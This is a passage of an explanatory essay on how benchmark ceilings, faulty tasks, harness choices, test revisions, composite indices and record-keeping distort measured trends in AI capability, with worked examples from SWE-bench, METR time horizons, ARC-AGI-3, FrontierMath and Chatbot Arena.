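| Assumed ceiling | Scores as a share of the ceiling | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 74.9% to 80.9% | 0.35 |
| 89.8% | 83.4% to 90.1% | 0.59 |
| 83.6% | 89.6% to 96.8% | 1.25 |

The last figure is more than three times the first. A gain of 1.25 logits in half a year would be faster than the steady model line in the earlier examples, which gained 2 logits a year. Part of the 1.25 logits may come from memorization rather than skill, but the plateau could easily result from using the wrong ceiling.

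After the audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test with longer tasks, and later audited that test too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated pipeline with a final human check flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, while engineers who reviewed the same suspect tasks counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

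The best model had already passed 587 tasks, or 80.3%, so at least some of the broken tasks can be passed. If none could, the highest possible score would be 72.6% by the lower count of broken tasks and 65.9% by the engineers' higher count. Even if the model passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 broken ones by the lower count, or 105 by the higher one.

This is partly because some broken tasks are too easy. Their hidden tests barely check the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. The pipeline found this fault in 4.1% of all tasks and the engineers found it in 9.4%, too few to explain the whole excess. Models presumably also met some of the unstated requirements by guessing or memorization, and the reviewers may have been too strict about some tasks. Subtracting the share of faulty questions from 100% is therefore a poor way to find a ceiling unless somebody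 also checks whether each fault makes a question easier or harder to pass.

### Longer tasks than the test contains

METR's time horizon has no maximum score, but the tasks used to measure it still limit how long a horizon can be measured reliably. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

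If a model still succeeds more than half the time on the longest tasks, its fitted curve crosses 50% at a task length longer than any in the test. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to only 31.

A rough calculation suggests that 31 tasks are too few to reliably distinguish a 16-hour horizon from a 64-hour one. On METR's tasks, a tenfold increase in length lowers success by about 1.08 logits. A model with a 16-hour horizon should then succeed on about 58% of eight-hour tasks, and a model with a 64-hour horizon on about 73%. With 31 tasks, the 95% interval around 58% is about 17 points either way, which includes 73%. The many shorter tasks help narrow the estimate, but only if success keeps falling with length along the same curve.

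Errors in the task lengths add to the problem. METR (2026) estimated in March that these errors make the strongest models' 50% horizons look too long. Correcting for them might lower those horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction. So when the test is too short, the horizon becomes less and less reliable instead of going flat as a percentage score does.

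Very high success rates are also hard to measure, even on short tasks. METR doesn't report the length of task that models can complete 99% of the time, partly because it would need many more very short tasks and partly because a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 2% of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect model would never reach 99%.

METR has since extended its tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new measurements in November. The update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks raise the limit of what the test can measure, but each one is more expensive to time with people.

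### Rescaling, error rates and logits

Analysts can correct a score history for its floor and ceiling in several ways. Here are the last five results from the invented test, with its floor of 25% and ceiling of 97%:

| Year | Score | Error rate | Logit | Rescaled score | Logit of rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 86% | 14% | 1.8 | 85% | 1.7 |
| 6 | 95% | 5% | 2.9 | 97% | 3.6 |
| 6.5 | 96% | 4% | 3.2 | 99% | 4.3 |
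| 7 | 97% | 3% | 3.5 | 100% | infinite |
| 7.5 | 96% | 4% | 3.2 | 99% | 4.3 |

Rescaling measures how far a score has got from floor to ceiling:

q = (score − floor)/(ceiling − floor)

Rescaling scores so that guessing is 0% and the best possible result is 100% makes tests with different limits easier to compare. It can't make a full test informative again, because it stretches the noise as much as the scores. It also depends on knowing the ceiling. On SWE-bench Pro, a ceiling of 72.6% would turn the best score into 111%. An analyst could instead estimate the ceiling by fitting a curve to the scores, but that works badly until the scores have clearly levelled off. METR gives this as one reason for not fitting an S-shaped trend to its time horizons. When only the early part of such a curve is visible, small differences in the data lead to very different upper limits.

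Error rates make progress near the top easier to see. A rise in score from 98% to 99% halves the error rate, which matters to anyone who has to find and correct the errors. But on the invented test, 3 points of every error rate come from the faulty questions. Between years 6 and 6.5, the error rate falls by a fifth, from 5% to 4%, while the avoidable errors fall by half, from 2% to 1%. The faulty questions therefore make progress look slower and slower as the models approach the ceiling. Error rates are also of little use near the floor. A model that improves from 1% to 2% doubles its successes, but its error rate falls only from 99% to 98%.

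Small error counts are another weakness. On MATH-500, o3 scored 99.2% and Claude Opus 4 scored 98.2%, so o3 failed four problems and Claude Opus 4 failed nine. That is more than twice as many errors, but a simple 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.7 to 7.

Logits also show progress near the floor. Close to 100%, they behave almost exactly like the logarithm of the error rate, so they have the same weaknesses. Ho and colleagues' S-shaped curve also levels off at 100%, so faulty questions affect their fit in the same way.

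Rescaling before taking the logit removes the faulty questions' effect if the ceiling is right, but it magnifies the noise even more. In the table, a score of 96% becomes 4.3. The standard error at 96% is about one point, and a score one point lower becomes 3.6, while a score one point higher becomes infinite.

A common way to avoid infinite logits is to add half a question to both the successes and the failures. A model with a perfect score then gets ln(43.5/0.5), or about 4.5, on a 43-problem test and about 6.7 on a 400-question test. Because a perfect score's logit now depends only on the length of the test, the correction alone can produce a jump when a longer test replaces a shorter one.

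### Scores that only mean "at least"

Censored regression treats a score at the limit as a lower bound on ability instead of a measurement. Economists often call it the Tobit model, after James Tobin. It assumes that ability follows a trend a + bt, where t is time, with normally distributed scatter of size s around it. Fitting the model means finding the values of a, b and s that make the results most probable.

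A result below the limit counts in the usual way, so the trend fits better the closer it passes to that result. For a result at the limit L, the method uses the probability that ability is at L or anywhere above it:

P(ability ≥ L) = 1 − Φ((L − a − bt)/s)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

We can apply this to METR's measurement of Claude Mythos Preview if we read it as "at least 16 hours". Suppose that models typically scatter around their trend by half a doubling, or a factor of about 1.4. The three trends in METR's January table and one invented, faster trend then do as follows:

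| Trend used | Predicted horizon | Probability of at least 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 8.6 hours | 4% |
| since 2023 | 10.8 hours | 13% |
| since 2024 | 15.2 hours | 44% |
| invented faster trend | 30 hours | 97% |

Even this incomplete measurement is evidence against the slow trends. But it can never show that a trend is too steep, even one that forecasts 300 hours, because a higher prediction always makes "at least 16 hours" more probable.

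Censored regression is better than fitting a straight line through all the scores or leaving out those at the test's limit. Suppose that ability rises by one logit a year from 0 to 6, but the test can't measure anything above 3. The recorded values are 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 3. A straight line through them has a slope of 0.5, half the true pace, and the graph shows a plateau even though ability kept rising. Leaving out the values at the limit gives the correct slope in this example. With real, noisy scores, it tends to make progress look too slow, because it removes models near the limit that scored high by chance and keeps those that scored low by chance.

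The correction can prevent a full test from looking like a halt in ability, but it can't show whether there was a halt. If ability had instead stopped at 4, the recorded values would have been exactly the same, and censored regression would again have given one logit a year, because it extends the straight line that it assumes.

The method also needs the right limit. If an analyst had set the limit for SWE-bench Verified at 100%, no score would have reached it, and the regression would have treated the plateau as real. With a limit of 75%, almost all the recent scores would have become lower bounds. The standard version also assumes that the scatter is the same at every level, but logits get noisier near the top.

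### Comparing a full test with one that has room

Better evidence about whether progress has halted has to come from tests that can still register improvement. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) compared 34 models on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The five best coding models were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, but their science scores were 9.1 points apart, so the near-tie in coding was not evidence that models in general had converged.

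This comparison has two weaknesses. Amin chose the five models by their coding scores, which makes a narrow range on the coding test more likely. The models might also be equally good at programming and differ only in science. A second programming test is more informative, and SWE-bench Pro, despite its faults, is the closest one available.

OpenAI reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or about 0.32 logits a month. During its slow half-year, SWE-bench Verified gained 0.06 logits a month if its ceiling is 100%, but 0.21 if its ceiling is the audited 83.6%. The two periods may overlap only in part, and faults in SWE-bench Pro make its pace uncertain. Still, using the audited ceiling removes most of the difference between the two tests, as we would expect if the programming models kept improving while SWE-bench Verified approached its ceiling.

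## Joining scores across new tests, corrected tests and new test conditions

Once the best models get near a test's ceiling, developers usually start reporting scores on a harder one, as OpenAI did when it moved from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro. Tracking progress across both tests then requires joining two sets of scores, and a mistake in joining them can look like a jump, a drop or a change in the pace of progress.

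The right way to join scores depends on what changed in the test. A harder successor has new questions. A corrected or re-weighted version keeps most of the old questions but repairs or removes some, or changes how much each counts. A new harness keeps the same questions but changes the software, memory or budget the model has to work with.

A new test often comes with new test conditions. FrontierMath Tier 4 allows a model at most a million tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. For FrontierMath Erdős, a newer test of open problems, Epoch AI allows $300 and 72 hours per problem. A model's scores on the two tests would therefore differ because of both the problems and the budget.

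### How examiners link two papers

School examiners face this problem every year, because they can't reuse last year's paper but still want to compare this year's students with last year's. They can have one group of students sit both papers. If the group averages 70 marks on the old paper and 62 on the new one, the new paper is about 8 marks harder, and the examiners can add 8 marks to every score on the new paper.

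The other solution is to include some of the same questions in both years' exams. If this year's students do better than last year's on the shared questions, they are probably a stronger group. The examiners then adjust for that before they judge how hard the new exam is.

Both methods work for AI, where the practice is called linking. Models that took both tests serve the same purpose as the students who sat both papers, and the unchanged questions in a corrected test serve as the shared questions. Models are convenient test-takers because they don't get tired and a tester can start each one afresh, with no memory of the first test. But the old models have to be available. When METR extended its set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer public.

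### An offset and its error

Suppose one model scores 90% on an old test and 40% on its successor. In logits, those scores are 2.2 and −0.4, so the new test is 2.6 logits harder. A later model takes only the new test and scores 60%, or 0.4 logits. Adding 2.6 gives 3.0 logits, so the later model would probably have scored about 95% on the old test. A graph that joined the published scores would show a fall from 90% to 60%, even though the later model is better.

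The offset has an error of its own. The standard error of a logit is roughly

1/√(np(1 − p))

where n is the number of questions and p is the share solved. With 100 questions per test, this is 0.33 for the score of 90% and 0.20 for the score of 40%. Together they give the offset a standard error of √(0.33² + 0.20²), or about 0.4 logits. The 95% interval for the offset runs from 1.8 to 3.4, which puts the later model anywhere from 90% to 98% on the old test, even before we count the noise in its own score.

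If ten models with similar scores had taken both tests, the average of their offsets would have a standard error of 0.4/√10, or about 0.12. The range for the later model would then narrow to between 94% and 96%. This assumes the ten models make independent mistakes. Ten versions of one company's model would narrow the range less, because they probably fail many of the same questions.

Errors also build up along a chain of tests. A history that runs through five tests has four joins. If each join has an independent error of 0.4 logits, the combined error between the first test and the last is about 0.8 logits, or about five months of progress for the model line that gains 2 logits a year.

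### When the slopes differ

A single offset works only if both tests have the same slope, so that a given gain in ability adds the same number of logits on each. If the new test is twice as steep as the old one, the later model's lead of 0.8 logits on the new test corresponds to only 0.4 on the old, and the model's estimated score on the old test is 93% instead of 95%.

This error is small because the two models are close in ability, but it grows with each later model. A series that rose by 1 logit a year on the old test would rise by 2 a year on the new one. The joined series would not jump at the join, but its pace would seem to double in the year the test changed. Anyone looking for a lasting change of pace could easily mistake this for a real one.

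An analyst can detect a difference in scale between two tests only if more than one model took both and those models differ enough in ability. If two models are 1 logit apart on the old test and 2 logits apart on the new one, the analyst can halve all differences on the new test before joining the scores. Ho and colleagues account for differences in scale by estimating a separate slope for each benchmark.

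In practice, the models that have taken both tests often have scores poorly suited to joining them. People tend to adopt a new test when the old one is nearly saturated, and at that point most models score close to zero on the new one. A model with 97% on the old test and 3% on the new one gives an offset with a standard error of 0.8 logits, twice as large as in the example. Two or three such models provide very little information about the slopes.

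### Why new tests look too hard at first

Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them and scores near zero give little information about a test's difficulty or slope.

Suppose the best model has a capability of 2.65, GPT-5's value on their scale, and scores 1% on a new test. The test's difficulty is about 7.2 if its slope is 1, but only about 3.0 if its slope is 12.

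A new model then scores 30% on the new test, while its results on other tests suggest a capability of 2.95. With a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 7.2, a score of 30% would require a capability of 6.4, almost seven years of progress at 0.55 units a year. The score fits the model's other results only if the test is much steeper and much less difficult than it first appeared.

The method fits all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so revising one test's values shifts the estimated capability of every model that took it and, through those models, the estimated difficulty of other tests. Most of these shifts are probably small, but past estimates on a common scale can change whenever new scores are added.

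### One model, one day, two harnesses

On ARC-AGI-3, the test of small games without instructions, the harness made more difference than several generations of models. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, which developers call compaction. ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's results with both on the day the model launched:

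| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best runs on the two harnesses are 37 points apart. The model scored higher with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort on the Standard harness.

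OpenAI had found a similar effect five weeks earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once it grew beyond 175,000 characters. When OpenAI enabled retained reasoning and compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

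No fixed offset can convert scores from one harness to the other. Switching harnesses raised the score by 1.4 logits for GPT-5.6 Sol, and by about 3.7 for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort and about 5.4 at low effort. The two models played different sets of games, and logits near 100% are unreliable, but the differences are too large for these two problems to explain them fully. Scores can be compared safely only if they come from the same harness.

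Many news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8%, although only the latter came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage did the same. That comparison shows a rise of 92 points, which overstates the 55-point rise on the Standard harness by 37 points.

It is harder to say which harness gives the better history. ARC Prize prefers a minimal interface that is the same for every company, and thinks a future generally intelligent system should be able to manage with it. OpenAI recommends the settings that people use in its products. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Strands Agents says that Claude Opus 5 completed every level with the right harness, although the model's official score is 30.16%.

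If that claim holds up under ARC Prize's conditions, scores on full-featured harnesses would have reached the ceiling with a model from July, and GPT-6 Astra would have shown no visible gain in September. The rise from 30% to 63% on the Standard harness would still be a real improvement, but a narrower one than it appears, because it would partly reflect how well models cope with a poor memory.

How much harder ARC-AGI-3 is than ARC-AGI-2 also depends on the harness. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, so ARC-AGI-3 is about 3.1 logits harder by the official scores but would be easier by the Strands Agents score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes the two harnesses, so readers can at least keep the two series separate.

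### A harness that made little difference

Harness effects aren't always large. METR uses two simple harnesses for most of its measurements, and some people suspected that it was underrating models by not using the developers' own programming tools. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this with one model from each of two companies.

METR had originally tested Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It had tested GPT-5 with Triframe, which proposes and rates several possible actions before carrying out the best one. METR then retested Claude Opus 4.5 with Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 with OpenAI's Codex. When it resampled the tasks and attempts at random many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

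METR also raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens to check whether the limit had held it back, and the time horizon barely changed. One reason for the result may be that Claude Code and Codex are mostly meant for work with a person who checks in often, whereas the model works alone on METR's tasks. GPT-5 sometimes ended its Codex runs by offering further help, although there was no user.

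Joining scores from these harnesses would therefore probably not create a false jump or drop. But METR's intervals are wide, so the choice of harness could still have a moderate effect. A model can also get the same score in two harnesses by solving different problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in OpenAI's web app and six in Epoch AI's usual harness, with only four in common.

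### Correcting a test that people already use

Epoch AI's mathematics test went through a much larger correction. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By the time the corrected version came out on 12 June, that share had risen to 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. The other 31 could serve as shared questions, but published scores usually don't show which problems a model solved. The alternative is to use models that took both versions. The consultancy behind Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) collected scores for two such systems, partly from a secondary ranking. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the original score for a third, GPT-5.5 Pro:

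| System | Original version | Corrected version | Original score divided by corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% | 72.5% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.6% | 78.0% | 0.51 |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | 75.6% | 0.63 |

A ratio makes more sense here than an offset in logits, because faulty problems cap the original scores. If no model could pass the 19 faulty problems, a perfect model would have scored 62% on the original version and 100% on the corrected one. A model's original score should then be about 0.62 times its corrected score.

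Joining scores from the original and corrected versions without adjusting them would show a large false jump. Google's system scored 48% on the original version in May, and Claude Fable 5 scored about 88% on the corrected version in June, an apparent rise of 40 points in a month. By the ratios in the table, Fable 5 would have scored between 43% and 56% on the original version, so little or none of the rise is certain to be progress.

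The correction alone can barely account for GPT-5.5's gain, although Digital Applied attributes most of the gain to it. The model solved about 17 of the 48 private problems in the original version, and needed about 29 or 30 of the remaining 41 to reach 72.5%. Even if all 17 stayed in the test and the model solved all 12 corrected problems, having failed them all before, its total would be only 29. Luck or different settings in the new run presumably contributed too. Google's system, unlike the other models, had no limit on computing power in its original run.

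Mixing scores from different versions of a test can also distort rankings. LLM Reference lists Qwen3.8 Max, which scored 46.3% on the corrected version, just above GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 39.6% on the original. On the corrected version, GPT-5.5 Pro leads Qwen3.8 Max by more than 30 points.

Smaller corrections are easier to handle. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes faults that Epoch AI found in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. For one, the grading program was at fault, so Epoch AI regraded the stored answers. The other problem was itself faulty, so Epoch AI corrected it, gave it again to every model that had scored above 10%, and adjusted their scores. These changes left no visible break in the score history. Models that had scored 10% or less were not retested and may have missed credit for the corrected problem, but this would have raised their scores by at most about 2 percentage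 points.

### Re-weighting and its limits

When a test changes its mix of questions, researchers might weight the old questions to match the new mix. Epoch AI did something similar after a competition in which teams of people worked on a selection of FrontierMath problems. It adjusted for the different mix of difficulty tiers to estimate what the teams would have scored on the full test.

The adjustment raised the teams' average to around 30%. However, Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* also applied it to a model, o4-mini, and got about 37%, when the model's score on the full test was already known to be 19%. This one comparison was enough to show that the adjustment was wrong. The problems in the competition may have been easier than others in the same tiers, in which case no weighting by tier could fix the comparison.

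### METR's longer list of tasks

METR's January update changed both the tasks and the software that runs them. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228 and left only 102 unchanged. The same models then got different time horizons:

| Model | Old tasks (minutes) | New tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
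| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The older models' scores moved down and the newer ones' moved up, much as they would if the new test had a steeper slope, so a single conversion factor would fit neither group. These changes also explain why the doubling time since 2023 is shorter on the new tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two sets measure slightly different trends. It considers the new set better, but the shorter doubling time doesn't by itself show that the models are improving faster.

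Joining scores from old and new tasks can exaggerate progress. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by a factor of 2.1 on the old tasks and 1.5 on the new ones. Comparing GPT-5's horizon on the old tasks with Opus 4.5's on the new ones would give a factor of 2.3, more than on either set of tasks alone.

METR's trend since 2019 also joins old and new values. METR didn't run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so it kept their old values and used new ones for later models. The doubling time stayed at 196 days, but the points fit a straight line slightly less well. If the values of the three oldest models would have fallen, as those of both versions of GPT-4 did, their old values are too high. The joined series would then make progress up to GPT-4 look too slow and the later speed-up look too large.

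To isolate the effect of the new software, METR ran five models on the old tasks with each version. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software. On the new tasks, the difference nearly disappeared for the three models METR tested, with o3 at 116 minutes on the old software and 119 on the new. So most of the shifts in the table probably come from the tasks and from chance. METR still lists the old and new measurements as separate series on its website, which is the simplest way to avoid joining scores that aren't comparable.

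### A correction to the arithmetic

The March 2026 correction changed how METR fitted success rates against task length, but not the tasks or the harness. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the earlier fits used a penalty that favoured shallow curves, which made the curves slightly too flat.

A strong model succeeds on most of the tasks, so its curve crosses 50% at the long end of the range of task lengths, and flattening the curve moves that crossing to even longer tasks. For a weak model, the crossing is at the short end and moves to even shorter tasks. By flattening the curves, the penalty therefore tended to lengthen the horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak ones, which would have made progress look slightly too fast.

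Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction equals about six weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. METR recalculated all the models, so its chart has no break. But someone who combined an uncorrected value for Claude Opus 4.5 with the corrected value of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 would understate the increase between them.

Other reasonable choices matter more for Opus 4.6, because its horizon is close to the end of the task range. If METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, its horizon would fall from 12 hours to 9, even though the model would have more successes. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallow. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

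The choice of tasks also affects some models more than others. Without the 34 tasks that METR has made public, most models' horizons change by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's falls by 40%, to just over 7 hours. Opus 4.6 did unusually well on a handful of the public machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can matter. If a record of horizons switched to private tasks just after Opus 4.6, it would show a false drop for the next model, and a correction based on the other models would not remove it.

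### Indices with a changing recipe

A composite index combines several benchmarks, so its scale changes whenever its components change. Suppose an index averages ten tests, and its publisher replaces a nearly saturated test, on which a model scores 95%, with a harder one, on which it scores 35%. The model's index score falls by 6 points even though the model has not changed.

The company Artificial Analysis often revises its Intelligence Index. According to TNW, GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on it at launch, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. The next day, Artificial Analysis released version 4.2, with harder tasks and more private tests. Harder tasks usually lower scores, so joining scores from the two versions without adjusting them would tend to show a false drop, and a newer model might look worse than an older one that it beats on every test they share.

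Changing the weights in an index can also change the order of models. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 points, the same as the model it replaced, despite large differences on individual tests. It made up answers less often and did better on long knowledge work tasks, but did worse on several other tests, including one weighted by the economic value of the tasks. Different weights could therefore have shown either progress or a decline.

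The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates each benchmark's difficulty rather than simply averaging scores, so adding a harder test shouldn't lower every model's score. Its values can still change later. In April 2026, Tech Jacks Solutions reported that GPT-5.5 Pro had a record 159 on the index and 40% on FrontierMath Tier 4. Two months later, the model scored 78% on the corrected version of that test.

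If all models' scores on a test rise together, the method can account for most of the change by lowering the test's estimated difficulty, and the models' estimated capabilities hardly change. But if older models kept their original scores while newer ones had only corrected scores, fitting both as one benchmark would create a false jump. Treating the two versions as separate benchmarks would avoid this, but it would give FrontierMath more weight. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves in effect doubles its influence.

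Small revisions can matter when models are close together. In Ho and colleagues' data, the ten best models were within about 0.2 capability units of each other, or little more than four months of progress at the average pace. A value saved from an old edition of the index can therefore make a new model wrongly appear to be above or below the record, unless the analyst takes both models' values from the same edition.

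## How reporting and record-keeping create steps

A history of best scores would look like a staircase even if the test, the harness and the scoring never changed, because it leaves out every result that isn't a record. Developers add more steps when they decide which models to release, which results to publish and which tests to use.

### Records among equally good models

Suppose that 100 equally good models take a test one after another, and their scores differ only by luck. The first model automatically sets a record. The second has an even chance of beating it. The third has one chance in three, because each of the three models is equally likely to have the best score. In general, the nth model sets a record with probability 1/n, whatever the shape of the noise, as Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, explain.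 The expected number of records is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2

About 2.9 of these records come from the first ten models and 2.3 from the other 90. A record set by model number n has an n/m chance of lasting until model number m, so one set by the 20th model has an even chance of lasting until the 40th, and one set by the 50th until the 100th. According to *Record occurrence and record values in daily and monthly temperatures* (2012), the records are spread evenly on a logarithmic time scale, apart from chance variation.

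If 100 equally good models were tested one after another, a graph of the highest score so far would still show quick early progress and then a plateau. If each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the final record would be about 6 points above the models' true level. Ott and colleagues kept only series with at least five records, but a series of 100 equally good models would often have that many.

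### Adding a steady trend

Franke and colleagues also study what happens when every attempt is slightly better than the last, a model that other researchers first used for sports records. For one convenient kind of noise, the Gumbel distribution, the chance that the nth attempt sets a record is

pₙ = (1 − e^(−c))/(1 − e^(−nc))

where c is the improvement from one attempt to the next. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3 on the same scale, so at c = 0.1 each model is better than the previous one by only 8% of the typical luck in a score. Even this small trend changes the series a lot:

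| | No trend | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected records among 100 models | 5.2 | 12.3 |
| Expected records among the last 50 | 0.7 | 4.8 |
| Chance that the 100th model sets a record | 1% | 9.5% |

With a steady upward trend, the waits between records stop getting longer, but the series still appears to have plateaus and jumps, even though the pace of improvement never changes. A new record comes every ten or eleven models on average, but about one wait in seven lasts more than 20 models. About one record in seven beats the previous one by at least as much as the trend adds over 20 models.

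Franke and colleagues found that, for several other kinds of noise, a record tends to make another one immediately afterwards less likely. If AI records come in clusters, as Yin and Wang believe, a steady trend with independent noise is a poor explanation for them.

Some findings follow almost entirely from the use of record scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits growth curves to the highest score so far on each benchmark. It reports that the leading models' performance rose monotonically on every major benchmark between 2020 and 2025, but a series of record scores can never fall.

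### Four ways to prepare the same scores

Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways to check whether such choices explained the faster progress since 2024:

| Preparation | What it contains | Effect on jumps | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records on release | each model that beat all earlier ones, at its release date | keeps lucky scores and large steps after long waits | gives busy periods more weight |
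| Named releases | main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | includes models that set no record | ignores a flood of minor variants |
| Daily maximum | the best score so far, repeated every day | draws flat stretches and vertical steps | looks faster when releases become more frequent |
| Daily interpolation | a straight line from each record to the next | turns every jump into a slope | doesn't change with release frequency alone |

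More frequent releases can make progress seem to speed up when it hasn't. Suppose that the best ability inside the companies rises by exactly 1 point a month. They release models scoring 100, 112 and 124 points a year apart, and then release one every month. The best public score, averaged over the days of each year, is 100 in the first year, 112 in the second and 129.5 in the third, so yearly progress seems to rise from 12 points to 17.5. This happens only because the public scores now lag less behind the companies' best models. Interpolating between releases gives yearly averages of 106, 118 and 130, a steady 12 points a year.

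Interpolation can also hide a real jump. If a new method added 20 points overnight after a year without progress, the interpolated line would show a year of gradual improvement. That line can only be drawn afterwards, because each day's value depends on the next record.

Comparing named releases avoids some of the luck in record scores, but the size of the steps then depends on how companies name their models. A company that saves a new version number for a big improvement will show larger steps than one that numbers every update.

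Epoch AI's main conclusion held for all four ways of preparing the data, so more frequent releases probably don't explain the change of pace in 2024. But all four start from the same published scores, so this check can't detect selective publication or leaked questions.

### Release dates

A release makes months of progress public on a single day. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, and no later model has led for much more than three months. The leading model has changed 17 times since early 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. At the index's recent pace of about 15 points a year, seven weeks of progress amounts to about 2 points. If developers had released only one leading model a year, the same pace would have produced steps of about 15 points.

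Some of these changes of leader may be noise. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.5 Pro is 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, and each model's interval is more than 11 points wide.

The date assigned to a model can affect the measured pace of progress as much as its score does. Epoch AI lists 20 December 2024 as the publication date of OpenAI's o3 and 16 April 2025 as its release date. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scored 2.9 points higher on the index. That is a rise of 4.6 points a year measured from o3's publication, or 9.4 measured from its release. An analyst who used publication dates for some models and release dates for others could therefore create an apparent change of pace by accident.

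### Publishing the best of many attempts

A developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores much like chess ratings, so a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time.

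Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models. They found that some companies tested several unreleased versions of a model at once and could choose which one to publish. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, even if the versions are equally good. To show this on the real site, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097.

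Arena, as the site's operators now call it, replied that the intervals for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was within the expected noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who publishes the higher score benefits from that noise.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. The paper's simulation is little help, because one passage gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions and another gives about 50 points from twenty. Arena says the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. Arena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

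A rough calculation gives a figure between the two. The identical copies had intervals of about 21 points either way, and with that much noise, the best of 27 equally good versions would initially score about 21 points too high.

If the versions differ in quality, part of the gain is real. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. But the hidden attempts still distort any history that measures waits by the number of attempts, as Yin and Wang's does, because a single published score could represent 27 attempts.

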